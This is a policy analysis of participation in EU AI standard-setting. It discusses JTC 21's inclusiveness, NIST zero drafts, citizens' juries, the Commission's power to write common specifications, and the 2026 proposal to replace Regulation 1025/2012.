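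The task group also planned performance indicators to help the working groups judge how inclusive they were. Its 2025 survey would make a good baseline, since it asked members whom they represented, how much time they could give and how well they knew the Act. The group has used the results to propose improvements, and could find out whether any of these had worked by repeating the survey with the same questions.

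The Annex III organisations can submit a formal opinion on a draft. The committee must consider and answer the opinion but doesn't have to follow it. Across all its work, CEN received 57 of these opinions in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 15 were unfavourable. Small Business Standards gained the right to submit them only in September 2024, so some of the increase may come from having a fourth organisation that could do so for the whole year.

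Training is the other main effort. *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) names lack of awareness and knowledge as one of the biggest barriers to taking part. AFNOR, the French national standards body, is using EU money to develop training materials for current and future members of JTC 21, and began by asking people what obstacles they had met. Training seems sensible, because Towers found that some trade unionists became interested once somebody explained what standards were.

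But a course can't give a union official more time or pay her committee fees. Disabled people also face accessibility barriers, particularly at national level, according to Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, reports his comments in its summary of a hearing there, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

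Seats achieve little without staff to fill them. By CEN's count, the environmental organisation ECOS had access to 236 of its technical groups in 2025, more than any other Annex III organisation. ECOS presumably has to choose a few of them and neglect the rest, which may partly explain why it does so little in JTC 21. A second expert, or a grant to pay one, would help ECOS more than another seat, because it could then use a seat it already has.

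### Early drafts that anyone can mark up

In most standards committees, outsiders see a draft only after the members have argued over it for a year or more. In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to involve them earlier. NIST collects ideas from the public and writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft". After taking comments, it offers the text to a private standards body, which develops it in the usual way. The first subjects included documenting AI models and data sets, and testing AI systems.

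Zero drafts address a problem that Shrishak described in European committees, where the first company to submit a text can set the framework for everyone else. With a zero draft, a public agency writes the first text. Commenters don't have to join anything, pay a fee or keep the text secret, and they can suggest a different approach before anyone has spent two years defending the current one.

When NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. But NIST wrote the final text of that guide itself, whereas with a zero draft, the standards body decides the final text. A consumer group could get a clause into NIST's version, and the standards body could remove it eighteen months later in a meeting the group couldn't afford to attend.

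A zero draft at least makes such a loss visible, because researchers can compare the finished standard with NIST's version and count how many outside suggestions remain. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do that for its drafts. The European Commission's own research centre could write zero drafts without breaking CEN-CENELEC's rules, since the texts would belong to the Commission. But it would need staff who can write good technical requirements, and JTC 21 has had trouble finding enough of them.

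Publishing drafts early may also bring in more of the same people. Anyone could reply to NIST's questions about AI agents, but most of the notable commenters were companies and trade associations. Free drafts are still long and technical, and somebody has to pay for the days spent reading them.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly recruit members by lottery instead of relying on people interested enough in the subject to volunteer. They usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw names from those who accept so that the group resembles the population. They normally pay the members and have experts brief them over several days. In the earlier formula, an assembly removes most of the cost (*C*) and gives each member a much better chance of affecting the result (*p*) than someone who sends in one comment among thousands.

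In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), the Alan Turing Institute and health researchers in Manchester set up two citizens' juries to consider whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Each jury had 18 people and met for five days. The organisers picked the jurors from applicants to match the population, so selection wasn't a pure lottery.

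Most jurors cared more about accuracy than explanations when a system was used to diagnose strokes or match kidney donors with patients. They put more weight on explanations when it helped decide who got a job interview or how to deal with an offender. The regulator and the Turing Institute drew on these results in their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which treats the setting as one of the factors that determine what kind of explanation people need.

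The jurors didn't write the guidance or need to know how to build a model. JTC 21 could use a jury similarly for its bias standard. The jury could discuss how many wrongful rejections are too many for a hiring tool, and the engineers could then write a test for that limit.

Other panels have had less to influence. Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act, the law most relevant to the panel's subject, in December 2023. The panel could still advise on later policy, but it came too late to influence the Act.

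The Commission ran a larger panel in 2023 on virtual worlds, a related subject. About 150 people from across the EU made 23 recommendations, and the Commission referred to them in the strategy it published that July. That is a better record than most consultations have, but the strategy was not legally binding, and the Commission had chosen the question. Officials can welcome general advice much more easily than they can accept a limit that companies oppose.

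The people who accept an invitation may also be unusual. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), by Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues, reports that typically only 2% to 5% of those invited are willing to take part. Organisers can correct for age or education when they draw the final names, but they can't easily correct for how much people like long discussions. Even so, the assembly is likely to resemble the general public more closely than a standards committee does.

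### Letting officials write the rules

A more drastic remedy is to take the work away from the standards bodies. Article 41 of the AI Act, as lawmakers passed it in 2024, lets the Commission write common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected soon. It must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes civil society, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the text. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

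The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it would reconsider writing common specifications if the finished AI standards were inadequate. In the meantime, it could publish guidance to fill the gaps. The threat may be useful even if the Commission never carries it out, because the drafters know that the Commission could replace their text.

The EU has already used common specifications for medical products. In December 2022 the Commission adopted a set for devices such as coloured contact lenses and liposuction equipment, which carry medical risks but have no medical purpose. The law required it to finish by May 2021, which was already a postponed deadline. The delay is a reason to doubt that officials would be much faster than standards committees, though one late text doesn't prove that they are slower.

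Many people in the standards world dislike common specifications. KAN, the German workplace-safety body, criticised them in a 2024 position paper, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, regards them as one of the system's unresolved problems. One fear is that they will become a parallel way of making standards, with less help from the engineers who have to use them.

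Moledo del Río would go further than the Commission. He told the EESC hearing that an accountable body with balanced representation should write the standards the EU requests, and that the EU should not outsource any of them to private bodies. He gave the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as examples. The Access Board, a federal agency, writes rules on how to make buildings and technology usable by disabled people. Thirteen of its 25 members come from the public, and most of them must have a disability. The other 12 represent federal departments.

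This gives the affected people votes, which none of the Annex III organisations has in CEN or CENELEC. It suits AI less well, because a hiring tool, an exam grader and a border-control system affect different people. The Access Board was also slow to update its rules on accessible technology, starting in 2006 and finishing in January 2017.

Moving the work to officials also helps outsiders only if the officials consult widely. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, criticise the Commission's planned changes to its consultation rules. They say the changes would let a single commissioner decide when to skip a consultation, and would set no requirements for balance or transparency when the Commission consults a selected group. Their main example is a set of sustainability laws, but the Commission could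 consult on AI rules in the same way.

### The proposed standardisation regulation

The Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would legally require several of these remedies. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities can take part effectively. The standards that support EU law would also be free to read.

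Standards bodies would have to publish a list of every stakeholder who helps develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies. If the list included participants' employers as well as their national bodies, it would settle most of the argument about who sits on JTC 21. The requirement would also give the Commission a clear legal basis for demanding openness, which the European Ombudsman asked about in April.

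The Commission also wants standards to be finished sooner. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the evaluation of the 2012 regulation highlighted the system's slow pace. The proposal contains clearer deadlines and would let companies use interim texts to help show that they comply with the law until the full standards are ready. The Commission expects these and other changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took about three and a half years, so AI standards may gain less than others.

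Speed and wide participation can conflict. In October 2025, for example, the boards gave JTC 21's most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. A deadline gives newcomers less time to learn and makes a committee less willing to reopen a question for them. The two aims conflict less if outsiders are paid for their time and can comment before the members have settled the main points. A rule that only adds names to the list of participants would slow the work without giving those people much more influence.

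The proposal would also let the Commission send requests to standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects this to help open-source software groups, many of which already work in such bodies. But a charity with one expert could have more committees to follow.

Before the Commission published its proposal, ECOS (2025) had asked for stable funding and for alternatives to traditional voting that would make up for civil society's limited representation. Groups representing small firms have given the proposal a mixed response. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited warns that the proposal could reduce small businesses' role in standards to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards and a builders' federation published a joint response. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation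 Regulation* (2026) welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the text. Sweden's government offices, for example, only asked Swedish organisations for their views on 6 November (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering*, 2026). Until the Parliament and Council agree, the 2012 regulation still applies. Hiring tools and similar systems have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements by December 2027, so JTC 21 will probably write most of its first standards under the old rules.
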